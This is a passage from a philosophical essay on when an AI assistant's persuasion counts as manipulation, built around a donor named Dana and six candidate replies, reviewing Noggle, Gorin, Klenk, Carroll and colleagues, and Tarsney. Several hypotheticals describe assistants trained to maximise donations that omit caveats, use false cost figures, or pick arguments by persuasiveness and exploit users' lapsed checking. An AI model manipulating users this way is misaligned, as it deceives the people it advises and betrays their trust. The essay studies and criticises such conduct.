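When the supposed mistake is factual, we usually know how to check it. We don't need a moral theory to see that $5,500 won't save 550 lives. But a moral argument can also change which considerations Dana attends to, how much weight she gives them and how she feels about them, and people disagree about what would be right for each of these.

In 1996 Noggle considered three possible standards: the ideals that are objectively correct, the ones the target accepts, and the ones the influencer believes are right for the target. He chose the third, partly because it makes manipulation work like lying. A person who says something she believes is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Similarly, on Noggle's view, a person who tries to lead someone astray is manipulating them even if she accidentally leads them somewhere better. He also argued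 that a rule against manipulation is useless unless people can tell when they are breaking it, and that speakers generally know what they are trying to do.

Noggle accepts an awkward consequence of this choice. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle says we should condemn him for his racism instead, and that he may well be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist. Gillian Brock raised a similar objection about an advertiser who honestly believes in his own emotional advertisements. Noggle replied that such a person isn't a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't a liar.

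The consequence is harder to accept for an assistant that talks to millions of people. Suppose its developers are convinced that Dana ought to give even if saving a life costs several times GiveWell's estimate. By their standard, the sentence about rough estimates would only distract her, so Reply C would not be manipulative for leaving it out. The more certain the developers were of their moral views, the more they could leave out without counting as manipulative.

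Dana's own standard gives a better answer here. The assistant omits the sentence because Dana would think it mattered, so by her standard the assistant is steering her away from something relevant. Noggle worried about using the target's standard because speakers often don't know what it is. That is reasonable for strangers, but an assistant with a record of Dana's earlier conversations may know a good deal about what she considers relevant.

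However, the target can also be wrong about what is relevant. In another of Noggle's examples, two people at dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One is a chemist with an annoying habit of brooding over his work, and his rival mentions a new finding in his field to start him brooding. The chemist is grateful for information that seems useful to him. His rival has still led him astray, because chemistry was the wrong thing for him to focus on that evening.

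Hanna prefers an objective standard, based on whether the belief, feeling or reason is in fact faulty. By this standard the sincere racist is manipulative, and so is reply C, whatever the developers think, provided the roughness of the estimates really is relevant. But to apply the standard to many moral arguments, we would need to know the moral truth.

Suppose two people review reply E. Ines thinks distance makes no moral difference, while Omar thinks we owe much more to our own communities than to strangers. They agree that the photograph will make Dana care more about the child. Ines says it corrects Dana's neglect of people she can't see. Omar says it makes her give a stranger too much weight, and he calls that manipulation. They could still disagree after any number of experiments on how photographs affect donors, because they disagree about ethics and not about Dana's mind.

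This brings back the difficulty that Allen Wood hoped to avoid by defining manipulation in terms of objective facts. If judging whether reply E manipulates Dana requires knowing how much she owes to distant children, we have to settle a large part of her original question first. People may also call an argument manipulative because they dislike its conclusion. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had described various sales practices as manipulative. She thought they were too ready to suspect manipulation when poorer people made choices that the two economists wouldn't have made.

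A more modest approach is to look for mistakes that Ines and Omar could both recognise. They can agree that Dana shouldn't believe false figures or act against her own considered judgment. They can also agree about some moral errors, because they can check whether a conclusion follows from a person's values without deciding whether those values are right. If the assistant told Dana that her belief in the equal importance of children's lives *obliged* her to give exactly a tenth, both reviewers could point out that it doesn't. This is probably the most useful standard for reviewers who disagree about ethics, but it won't settle every case, and it helps least with replies that change how much weight Dana gives a consideration.

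### How a sound argument could still mislead

A sound argument doesn't seem manipulative on any of these accounts. It works through deliberation, and the person can see every step. Its premises are true, so it doesn't depend on a false belief. It doesn't require anyone to act against their own judgment, and a sound moral argument can't lead to a moral falsehood, whichever moral theory is correct.

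But Noggle's ideals also cover what a person attends to while deciding. This explains how Jack could manipulate Jill with a fact she already knew, and how the rival could ruin the chemist's evening with true news.

Suppose Dana once told the assistant she was thinking of giving the same $5,500 to a food bank in her town. Reply B's argument is still sound, but whether she ought to give to global health depends partly on the reasons for supporting the food bank. If the assistant picks reply B because a vivid argument about children's lives will keep her from thinking about the food bank when she decides, it is trying to narrow her attention. It does this without withholding information, since she knows more about the food bank than it does.

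Not every argument for one side is manipulative on these grounds, since nobody can mention everything and people have to consider reasons one at a time. On Noggle's account, drawing attention to something is manipulative only if the speaker is trying to give it more prominence than it deserves. Inviting Dana to object helps, because she can then bring the food bank back into the discussion, but it helps less if the argument has already convinced her that there is nothing left to discuss.

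Some philosophers think that even an argument with no such defect can manipulate. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because those arguments will get her elected. He considers this manipulation. Noggle's account can't easily classify it that way, because the voters are right to accept good arguments for a true conclusion. One could say that their mistake is trusting an insincere speaker, but Klenk replies that this comes close to explaining manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated.

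### What the view implies for the six replies

In Reply F, the assistant manipulates Dana because it relies on a false belief to influence her. This is manipulation even if she ought to give. In Reply A, the assistant doesn't manipulate her, since it gives her the relevant considerations and doesn't try to lead her away from any of them.

Reply C manipulates her by her own standard, and by any objective standard on which donors should consider how reliable an estimate is. Only Noggle's 1996 standard might not count the reply as manipulation, and only if the assistant's designers sincerely thought the missing sentence was irrelevant. That exception seems a better reason to doubt the standard than to excuse the reply.

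Reply B, as written, doesn't manipulate Dana. Its argument is sound, the assistant tells her that the figures are rough, and her belief about children's lives is clearly relevant to her question. Choosing the argument to fit that belief doesn't damage her reasoning, but choosing it to draw her attention away from the food bank would. On this view, the effect on her attention matters more than whether the assistant chose the argument for her.

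Reply E is similar to Noggle's example about Rwanda. The reply is harmless if the photograph brings Dana's concern closer to what the child's situation warrants, and manipulative if the assistant uses it to push her concern beyond that. Ines and Omar will disagree about how much concern the situation warrants.

Reply D raises the same question about the phrase "allow about one death a year", but it also exposes a gap in Noggle's 1996 account. Klenk points out that a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where pupils will reach for it wants them to eat salad and isn't trying to make them reason badly, even if he expects that they won't really think about it. Similarly, an assistant might use reply D because training rewarded whatever wording led to more donations. That process need not include any representation of how much weight a death *ought* to have in Dana's decision. If so, the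 reply violates no standard held by the influencer, and Noggle's test would not count an assistant as manipulative if it had never taken her reasoning into account.

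## The view that manipulation is indifference to good reasons

Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulators by what they try to do to someone's mind, so it can miss an assistant that ignores Dana's reasoning. Claudia Mills, Moti Gorin, Marcia Baron and Michael Klenk look instead at how the influencer chooses a method. On their view, roughly, someone manipulates Dana if they influence her in whatever way works, without caring whether the method gives her good reasons.

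### Reasons as causal levers

Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A manipulator cares whether an argument will move the listener, not whether it supports the conclusion, and a bad argument may move the listener just as well as a good one. Mills therefore defined manipulation as knowingly passing off bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound ones.

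In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) points out that this definition is too narrow. In one of his examples, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James exploited Jacques's existing belief that atheism was a reason for suicide, but never told him that it was. Mills could widen her definition to include people who exploit a mistake the target has already made.

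But Gorin thinks the wider definition fails too, because it conflicts with Mills's own remark about levers. If manipulators care only about what works, they will use good reasons whenever good reasons work best. When they do, they aren't disguising anything or exploiting a mistake, yet they treat reasons exactly as they do when they use bad ones.

### Manipulating people through their reasoning

In Gorin's Election example, Jones is running for President of the United States. He can't win without substantial support from religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes Scripture when he argues for his platform in public. He is very sceptical about God, Scripture and the rest of these voters' faith. Some religious conservatives vote for him largely because of the religious rhetoric.

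Jones plausibly manipulated these voters, but he didn't bypass their reason. He used the quotations because he expected them to infer that he was like them, treat that as a reason to vote for him, and act on it. People can therefore manipulate others *through* their rational capacities, and a reply may be manipulative even if Dana thought it over.

In the Election case, Jones's voters wrongly believe that he shares their faith, so the case doesn't show that anyone can manipulate with *good* reasons. Gorin offers two other cases to show that.

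- **Trust Me.** A speaker plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To win the listener's trust, the speaker gives sensible advice and sound arguments, makes true claims that are easy to check, and criticises liars. The speaker then has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie.
- **Global Warming.** Green is running for President only to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she would lose if she made that her central promise. She asks polling experts what voters want, adopts the most popular policies on everything else, argues persuasively for them and wins. Most of her voters oppose the environmental policies that she then pursues.

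Gorin adds that Green's popular policies may be the right ones, in which case her voters support them for good reasons. He still thinks she manipulated the voters, and that the speaker in Trust Me manipulated the listener with every piece of good advice.

These cases support Gorin's view less clearly than he suggests. Green's voters don't know what she most wants to do in office, and a critic could say that she manipulated them by hiding this, not by the arguments she gave. That objection is harder to make about Trust Me. Gorin replies that the listener had good reason to trust the speaker, who told the truth throughout and would never get to deliver the lie. But the listener doesn't know why the speaker was honest. In both cases the speaker hides how they choose what to say, and the dispute is over whether that matters when what they say is good.

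In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Green's platform tracked the polls instead, so she would have argued for worse policies if voters had wanted them.

### Recklessness and carelessness

The word "deliberately" may be too strong. Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about how. The manipulator needn't even be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

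Baron also describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in influencing other people. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, such as by letting a drunk friend drive home. David's silence in the diner might be another example. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, excess alone can't define manipulation. Coercion is also excessive, and a person who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop goes too far without manipulating anyone.

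Klenk says, more specifically, that manipulators don't care whether their method "reveals reasons", meaning that it helps a person to do what she has reason to do because she recognises the reason. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons as well as arguments can. Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is false. Similarly, a manipulator needn't want Dana to reason badly.

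On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the means used. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating the people who walk past it, even if he doesn't care about their lives. Developers who are deeply worried about malaria could still build an assistant that manipulates Dana if they let it use any argument that brings in the money.

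### The argument with the highest score

Suppose developers train an assistant to raise donations. Before it answers Dana, it drafts several arguments and predicts how likely she is to give after reading each. It predicts 40 per cent for the sound argument in reply B and 30 per cent for the $10-net argument in reply F, so it sends reply B. Then Dana's neighbour Luis, who is less careful with numbers, asks the same question. The two predictions are reversed for him, so it sends him reply F.

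The assistant treated them the same way. Dana received a sound argument only because sound arguments work on her. This suggests testing whether the assistant would still have sent her the argument if it had been just as persuasive but unsound. If so, the argument's soundness had nothing to do with the choice.

Klenk states a similar test as two conditions on a careful influencer:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
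2. The method that the influencer chooses would reveal reasons.

Anyone who fails either condition manipulates. The assistant's reply to Dana meets the second condition, but it may or may not meet the first. If Dana spots every false premise, an unsound argument would score badly with her and the assistant would choose another. The assistant would then meet the first condition, but only because Dana was vigilant, which is why the test above holds persuasiveness fixed. The second condition seems too strict because, read literally, it counts an honest adviser as a manipulator if their figures turn out to be wrong. Klenk's informal description, that manipulators choose a method because it works and not because it reveals reasons, is better than his conditions.

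Developers can test what an AI assistant would have done in other circumstances, whereas with a human adviser we would usually have to guess. They can give the assistant pairs of equally persuasive arguments, one sound and one unsound, and see whether it chooses the sound ones. They can then make the unsound arguments gradually more persuasive. An assistant that switches to the unsound argument for one extra percentage point of persuasiveness gives very little weight to soundness, while one that never switches clearly passes the test. Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing, but this kind of indifference comes in degrees.

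An assistant can also fail because of its instructions. The chatbot ethics coach in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* was instructed to steer a user who rated an event 3 and a user who rated it 7 in opposite directions. The user's initial rating determined the direction, regardless of what could be said about the event, so we can tell without reading any of the arguments that the steering didn't track reasons.

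### Whether Dana is worse off

We can use the counterfactual test to judge whether the assistant is at fault, but not whether Dana is worse off. She has read a sound argument, along with a warning that the estimates are rough, and may well be better informed than before. The assistant is equally at fault in Luis's case, but unlike Dana, he has an obvious loss, because he now believes that he can save 550 lives a year.

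*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) similarly separates manipulative influence from being manipulated. Klenk argues that someone can have a complaint without having a false belief. Suppose Iago schemes to convince Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and it happens to be true. Othello's belief is correct, but he can still object to how he came by it, whether Iago is a man or a cyborg. If he had got the same idea from a bad dream, nobody would have manipulated him. Klenk concludes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way.

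Dana's complaint would then be that she was entitled to an adviser that cared whether its reasons were good. This is plausible, since she came for advice, but a defender of the assistant will ask what she has lost.

### Why the origin matters if Dana can check the argument

The defender has a good case. An argument is sound or unsound regardless of who produced it or why. If a mathematician who cares only about prize money publishes a correct proof, it is still a proof. Dana can decide whether she accepts the first step of reply B, look up GiveWell's figures for the second, and see that the conclusion follows. After that, the assistant's scores give her no reason to doubt the conclusion, and rejecting the argument because of its source would be bad reasoning.

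This works for a single argument that Dana has checked in full. But she can't check everything, and an assistant is useful largely because she doesn't have to. She can look up GiveWell's estimate, but she can't redo the research behind it in an evening or see the arguments that the assistant drafted and didn't send. Reply B gives her a *pro tanto* reason, but to work out what she ought to do, she also needs some idea of the other relevant reasons. She will naturally assume that the assistant chose what seemed most important. If it chose what scored highest, she is relying on a judgment of importance that it never made.

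Dana's trust can also become misplaced over time. Suppose she checks the assistant's first ten arguments, finds them all sound, and reasonably stops checking. Her evidence comes entirely from a period when unsound arguments scored badly because she would have caught them. Once she stops checking, they may score better, and the assistant will then start to send them. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring argument can therefore exploit her trust without a plan to do so, unlike the speaker in Trust Me, who needed one.

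So the way the assistant selects arguments matters even if the one in front of Dana is sound.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. The algorithm might end up with tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them, though it may seem odd to accuse software of not caring about good reasons.

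If manipulation requires intent, nobody manipulated Luis, unless the developers of his assistant meant it to mislead people. If it doesn't, it is hard to explain why the odd lighting in Renzo's story didn't manipulate Bianca. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors hold that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls their influence "manipulation-like". Both proposals let us keep the strict sense for agents with intentions. They don't settle whether the looser kind of influence is equally objectionable, and a rule for AI systems would presumably have to cover it whatever we call it.

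Klenk's account doesn't require intention, because a system can lack concern for reasons without having a mind. But lighting also lacks concern for reasons. The difference must be that the assistant selects among possible influences according to their effects, and lighting doesn't. The counterfactual test already includes this restriction because it tests how something chooses.

Blaming careless designers makes sense for the donation assistant, whose developers rewarded it for gifts and ignored whether its arguments were sound, and it identifies someone who can be held responsible. But careful developers may also end up with a system that sends Luis reply F, and he would still have the false belief even though they had not been negligent.

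*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition that avoids claims about minds. A system manipulates, on this definition, if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" and does so intentionally and covertly. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would earn more reward in training. It acts intentionally if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. The "as if" covers systems that have no incentives, such as an untrained program that happens to shift people's beliefs systematically.

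Carroll and colleagues count a language model as manipulative if its developers trained it to win human approval and, across a wide range of situations, it covertly influences people to approve more. They also consider a recommender system that is just a table of fixed responses. If it covertly influences one person in one setting and acts randomly everywhere else, it probably isn't manipulative. A single reply to Dana is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, much weaker than a pattern across thousands of users.

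As they acknowledge, their definition has a technical problem because any behaviour maximises *some* objective. If the assistant sent reply *x*, that reply maximises the function *f* with *f*(*x*) = 1 and *f*(*y*) = 0 for every other reply *y*, so the assistant looks as if it were pursuing *x*. One solution is to count only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. "Send each user the argument most likely to make them give" is a short rule that would predict millions of replies. A list of what each user received would not count, because it is as long as the behaviour it describes and so explains nothing.

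The definition also differs from Klenk's in how it treats knowledge and assent. Suppose the assistant tells Dana that it sends whichever argument is most likely to make her give, and she agrees to go on. For Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded. For Klenk, the assistant is still manipulating her, because it still doesn't care whether its arguments are sound. Klenk seems right about the assistant, since disclosing its indifference doesn't remove it. But the disclosure would help Dana decide how much to check. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, avoids the question of intent by defining manipulation through its effects.

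### What the view implies for the six replies

Since everything depends on how an assistant chooses, two assistants could send Dana the same words and only one of them manipulate her.

Reply F is manipulative because the assistant uses it for its effect on Dana, with no regard for whether its premise is true. Reply C is manipulative too. The missing sentence would have helped Dana see how strong her reason was, and the assistant dropped it to get her agreement. The developers sincerely thought the sentence was irrelevant. That might have been a defence under Noggle's 1996 standard, but it isn't one on this view, because the assistant left the sentence out for a different reason.

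In reply B, the assistant picks an argument that rests on Dana's belief about children. It might do this because people recognise a reason more easily when it starts from something they accept, or only because they are then more likely to agree. Reply B is rational persuasion if the assistant would have dropped an equally persuasive but unsound argument. The donation assistant manipulates her when it sends the same text, even if she checks every step and is no worse off. This is a criticism of the assistant, and the argument itself is still a good one.

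Reply A doesn't push Dana towards either answer, so it is hard to call it manipulative. But an assistant might send it only because users rate balanced answers highly, and that assistant would flatter her if users rated flattery higher. Dana would then have little reason to trust its next reply, even though this one is good.

Reply D is manipulative if training rewarded whatever wording led to more donations, but not if the assistant chose the wording to put a moral claim to Dana. The photograph in Reply E can reveal a reason if it helps her grasp what malaria does to a child. But if the assistant would just as readily have sent a stock photo of a healthy child had that raised more money, it isn't using the photograph to show her anything.

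## The view that influence is legitimate if it survives disclosure and reflection

Dana can't tell from reply B why the assistant chose it. The simplest remedy would be for the assistant to add, "I picked this argument because you have often said that every child's life matters equally, and I expected it to persuade you." On the fourth view of legitimate influence, reply B is legitimate if its influence would survive that disclosure and some careful thought.

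### Three transparency tests

A transparency test asks whether an influence would still work, or whether people would still accept it, if they knew how and why someone was using it. There are at least three such tests, and they can give different results:

- The effectiveness test asks whether the influence would still work on Dana if she knew about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation quotes Alan Strudler, who describes a kind of manipulation that succeeds "only because the person is unaware" of how it works.
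- The willingness test asks whether the speaker would be willing to tell her.
- The acceptance test asks whether Dana would accept the influence once she knew. Noggle cites a definition of this kind from the political scientist James Fishkin. On Fishkin's definition, a message manipulates someone if its purpose is to change her views in a way she would not accept if she thought about it under good conditions.

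These tests resemble Kant's principle of publicity. In a 1795 essay on peace between states, Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is "incompatible with publicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test applies to political principles and is only a necessary condition, so a policy that passes may still be unjust. The test is also hypothetical, because a government needn't publish its principle as long as it could.

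In one of Kant's examples, a smaller state divides the territory of a large one. The large state can't announce a principle of taking over such neighbours, because the small states would unite against it, and Kant takes this as a sign that the principle is unjust. Here he is testing whether the plan would still work if it were made public. In his general argument, he seems to be asking whether an ideal and rational public would accept the principle.

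Whether a plan would still work after being announced is a poor guide to whether it is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on publicity points out that a state so strong that nobody would intervene could announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. Police who announced the date of a raid on the local mafia would find nobody there, but this doesn't make the raid unjust.

The police could still announce that they sometimes carry out surprise raids. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, similarly distinguishes disclosing a type of influence from disclosing each instance, or token, of it. A government could announce that it puts subliminal images in television programmes, but viewers still couldn't notice any particular image. When a school cafeteria puts healthy food first in the line, an attentive pupil can work out what the manager is doing. Bovens asks only that a watchful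 person be able to spot each instance. He doesn't ask the manager to put up a sign, because such techniques "work best in the dark".

Dana would have type transparency if the company's help page told users that the assistant tailors its arguments to them. She could also spot the instance in reply B, because she only has to remember what she has said about children. She would find it much harder to notice the missing sentence in reply C, because she would have to compare the reply with GiveWell's own account of its estimates, and nothing in the reply gives her a reason to look.

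De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people may be able to resist a nudge even if it isn't transparent. For example, if Dana always waits a week before she donates, she may resist an appeal without ever realising that someone designed it to hurry her.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick rejected publicity as a requirement. He thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly secret too. Developers who followed Sidgwick might defend reply C on the grounds that the missing sentence saves lives as long as users don't find out. This defense is consistent if only results matter. But the plan is risky for a product with millions of users, because one leaked instruction could make them doubt every figure the assistant had given them.

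### Guilt trips and tact

Guilt trips show why the effectiveness test isn't enough. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) describes a daughter who makes a trivial decision about her own life. Her mother asks how she can do this after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. The influence passes the effectiveness test because it works on someone who knows about it, but it is clearly manipulative.

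Radim Belohrad replies that we should ask whether the manipulator could be explicit about what they are doing, which is close to the willingness test. The mother could hardly say, "This is none of my business, but I'm making you feel guilty so that you'll do what I want," and expect it to work. Cohen agrees that this admission would normally spoil a guilt trip, but denies that admitting to an influence always stops it from working. Doctors sometimes tell patients that their pills are placebos, and there is growing evidence that the pills still help.

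Some people would also be willing to explain their guilt trips. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses Anne Barnhill's example of Mike, who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York because he thinks it is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike thinks she *ought* to feel extremely guilty, so he has no reason to hide what he is doing. His influence can pass the effectiveness and willingness tests, but it fails the acceptance test if Janice would conclude on reflection that he had made her feel far guiltier than the situation warranted.

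Tact has the opposite problem. Suppose a lecturer has to criticise a nervous colleague's first class. He begins with what went well, because he knows she won't take in the criticism until she has calmed down. If he explained this, the praise would reassure her less, so he would be unwilling to explain it. He therefore fails the first two tests, but if she found out a month later, she would probably be grateful.

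Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is often a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when reasoning with them wouldn't work. On a broad definition like Cohen's, the lecturer may be manipulating his colleague harmlessly. Others would say he isn't manipulating her at all. Either way, he hasn't wronged her by keeping quiet about his method.

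The acceptance test gives the best answers in these cases, but its verdict depends heavily on when we ask. Dana might approve of almost anything on the evening after her donation, when she is proud of herself. She might reject a fair argument because she has just learned that the assistant remembers her old conversations. Fishkin's definition deals with this by referring to "good conditions", which raises the question of what those conditions are.

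### Tarsney's definitions

The philosopher Tarsney describes conditions that we could, at least roughly, create. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice if:

1. someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to it, and
2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. We don't assume that she draws the right conclusions from this information, reasons well or has unlimited time.

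A statement is then deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney uses "endorse" because the better-informed Dana is advising the actual one. The better-informed Dana has already read up on malaria nets, so she would not need to do so before giving, but she might well advise the actual Dana to read up on them first.

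Tarsney asks whether Dana would endorse the belief or choice that the influence leads to, whereas the acceptance test concerns whether she would accept the influence itself.

Suppose Dana's credence that she ought to give a tenth of her salary is 0.3, meaning that she thinks it 30 per cent likely, and that it would be 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. She therefore starts 0.3 away from the view she would endorse. The results for four possible replies are:

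| Credence after the reply | Distance from 0.6 | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.28 | No |

The reply that takes Dana to 0.95 pushes her in the right direction but much too far. The last row is less satisfactory because an assistant could make her far more confident than she would be on reflection and still pass, if she had started slightly further below that level than she ended above it.

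For questions in general, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes unwarranted near-certainty more heavily. If *p* is Dana's credence, its divergence from 0.6 is 0.6 ln(0.6/*p*) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − *p*)). The divergence is about 0.19 for her original credence of 0.3 and about 0.25 for 0.88, so the last reply would now count as deceptive. This stricter measure seems better for an assistant that can make people very confident.

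For choices, Tarsney compares what Dana does with what she would have done if the assistant had said nothing. Suppose she would have given two per cent, and a reply leads her to give ten. The reply is manipulative if she would regard ten per cent as worse than two from the semi-ideal vantage point. If she would think five per cent best from there but still prefer ten to two, the reply is not manipulative by this test.

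A reply can improve Dana's beliefs and still make her choice worse. Suppose she gives whenever her credence is above 0.5, and her credence starts at 0.2 but would be 0.4 under semi-ideal conditions. A reply that raises it to 0.55 is not deceptive, since it brings her closer to the view she would endorse, but it is manipulative, since it leads her to make a gift she wouldn't endorse.

### Why Tarsney looks at effects

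Tarsney thinks that even if AI systems have intentions, it would be hard to identify particular ones. Often we can't rely on the intentions of the humans involved either. If a political campaign has a language model write individual messages to voters, some may be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing. In practice, it is the effect on people that matters, and a system that persuades voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is happening inside it.

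Tarsney objects to Carroll and colleagues' "as if" definition of manipulation because a system's behaviour might push people consistently in one direction without fitting any coherent set of incentives. He also drops their requirement that the influence be covert.

Because this definition ignores intentions, an assistant that gives Dana a false figure in good faith can deceive her, whereas on Renzo's account it would only have misled her. That is acceptable for finding out which systems lead people astray, but it isn't a good basis for blaming anyone. Deference also doesn't matter in itself under this definition. Tarsney allows that an AI might be so trustworthy that people follow its advice without deliberating, and he sees no manipulation in this if they end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

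### Why he uses the person's own standard

We could judge a reply by whether it leads Dana to believe what is true and do what is good, rather than by what she would endorse. Tarsney rejects this test because it could permit, or even require, deceiving people for their own good or the good of others. For example, an assistant might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people keep the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. In another of his examples, which closely resembles Dana's case, an assistant might exaggerate the psychological benefits of giving to charity. Deciding when such deception was benign would require controversial judgments about what is good, and in practice AI systems would end up promoting the values of their developers or regulators.

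Tarsney's view helps with the disagreement between Ines and Omar about the photograph in reply E. They can ask how much concern for a distant child Dana herself would think appropriate after reading everything relevant and taking her time, and they don't have to settle how much she ought to care.

But Dana's own standard can also be bad. A man might believe that the moon landings were faked, and go on believing it even after seeing all the evidence and thinking about it for a year. If an assistant briefly persuades him of the truth, it moves him away from the belief he would endorse, so by this definition it deceives him. Requiring him to reason well would fix the problem, but then somebody has to decide what counts as reasoning well, which Tarsney wanted to avoid. It seems better to accept the odd result and not treat the definition as a complete account of deception.

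The definition also takes a lot of work to apply. Tarsney describes an experiment that would compare people's initial views, their views after reading an AI's output, and their views in the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. Running it for a single model would take thousands of hours of human work.

### Whether reflection includes every moral argument

The relevant information is fairly clear when Dana wants to know what a malaria net costs, but less clear when she wants to know what she ought to do. Tarsney describes available information mainly as records in various media that form a public body of evidence. These records presumably include works of moral philosophy, but do the arguments in them count as relevant information, or only the facts?

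The view a person would endorse has to be the one she would reach after considering the relevant moral arguments as well as the facts, because a definition of deception that counted only facts would condemn moral teaching, and that can't be right. Suppose Dana reads everything about malaria, nets and household budgets, and her credence stays at 0.3 because the argument in reply B never occurs to her. If reply B then raises her credence to 0.5, it is deceptive under the facts-only definition, because it has moved her away from the view she would endorse. The same would be true of almost any moral argument that taught someone something they would not have worked out alone.

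But Dana might not live long enough to consider everything philosophers have written about duties to distant strangers, so a real experiment would have to give her a selection. We can often choose readings on a factual question so that further reading would be unlikely to change her conclusion. The selection may decide the result on a moral question, though, and we were partly trying to find out whether an assistant had selected its arguments fairly.

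A further problem arises if the assistant composes an argument for giving that nobody has published. Because the argument isn't yet available to humanity, it plays no part in what Dana would conclude under semi-ideal conditions, and the assistant counts as deceiving her if the argument leads her away from that conclusion. The same argument might have been acceptable if someone had posted it online the day before. A sensible amendment would add any argument the assistant offers, along with the best replies to it, to the information Dana considers.

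### Whether the order of the arguments matters

Even if we agreed on what Dana should read, she would still have to read one thing first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation makes this point about doctors, who can tell a patient both the survival rate and the fatality rate of an operation but have to give one before the other.

Dana's reading might go in two ways. If she begins with arguments for impartiality, she comes to think that distance makes no moral difference. When she later reads about special duties to family and neighbours, they look like a respectable name for favouritism. Her credence settles at 0.8. If she begins with special duties, she comes to think that closeness is morally basic, and the arguments for impartiality seem to leave out what matters in human relationships. Her credence settles at 0.3. In both cases she has read the same pages and thought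 about them for as long as she needed.

Suppose Dana's actual credence is 0.5 and the assistant moves it to 0.7. The assistant has brought her closer to the view she would endorse if she would have settled at 0.8, but has deceived her if she would have settled at 0.3. Averaging the two endpoints gives 0.55, which makes the reply deceptive because it moves her further from that average, but Dana wouldn't hold a credence of 0.55 after either course of reading.

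How often this happens is an empirical question. More time, or rereading everything in reverse order, might bring the two endpoints together. If they stay apart, Dana's reflective view is best described as a range from 0.3 to 0.8, and reflection gives her no reason to reject any movement within it. But the assistant is then free to move her anywhere in that range.

Some ways of ordering the arguments can be less legitimate than others, even though no order is neutral. The political scientist William Riker discussed the chairman of an aviation club, who arranged the club's votes on which planes to lease so that his own favourite would win. Riker saw nothing wrong with this, since any agenda would have affected the outcome. When Riker applies the same reasoning to electoral districts, Noggle answers that the lack of a uniquely correct way to draw them doesn't make every way equally legitimate.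 Similarly, an assistant has to put some argument first, but it can choose one because it makes the others easier to understand, or because Dana is more likely to give if she reads it first. We can't learn by reflection which of these it did, so we have to look at how the assistant chose, as Klenk's account does.

### Arguments that secure their own endorsement

An argument can also change the values by which Dana later judges it. Suppose the assistant tells her that her attachment to her own plans is only a bias in her own favour, and that any doubts she has about giving come from that bias. She accepts this, and a year later she is giving away half her salary. She is now glad that the assistant told her this, though she would have been horrified if we had described all this to her beforehand.

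We can't rely only on the later Dana's approval, because any influence that changes people's values thoroughly enough will win their approval afterwards. A cult could pass this test by being good at converting people. But the earlier Dana shouldn't have a veto either. A man who grew up despising a neighbouring people might refuse in advance any influence that would make him befriend them, and he would be wrong to refuse. Noggle counts it as rational persuasion when someone leads people to examine even their deepest values rationally, so a change of values isn't in itself a sign of manipulation.

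Semi-ideal conditions don't solve this problem, because reading all the available moral arguments may also change Dana's values. The endorsement that counts would then be based on values the arguments had already changed.

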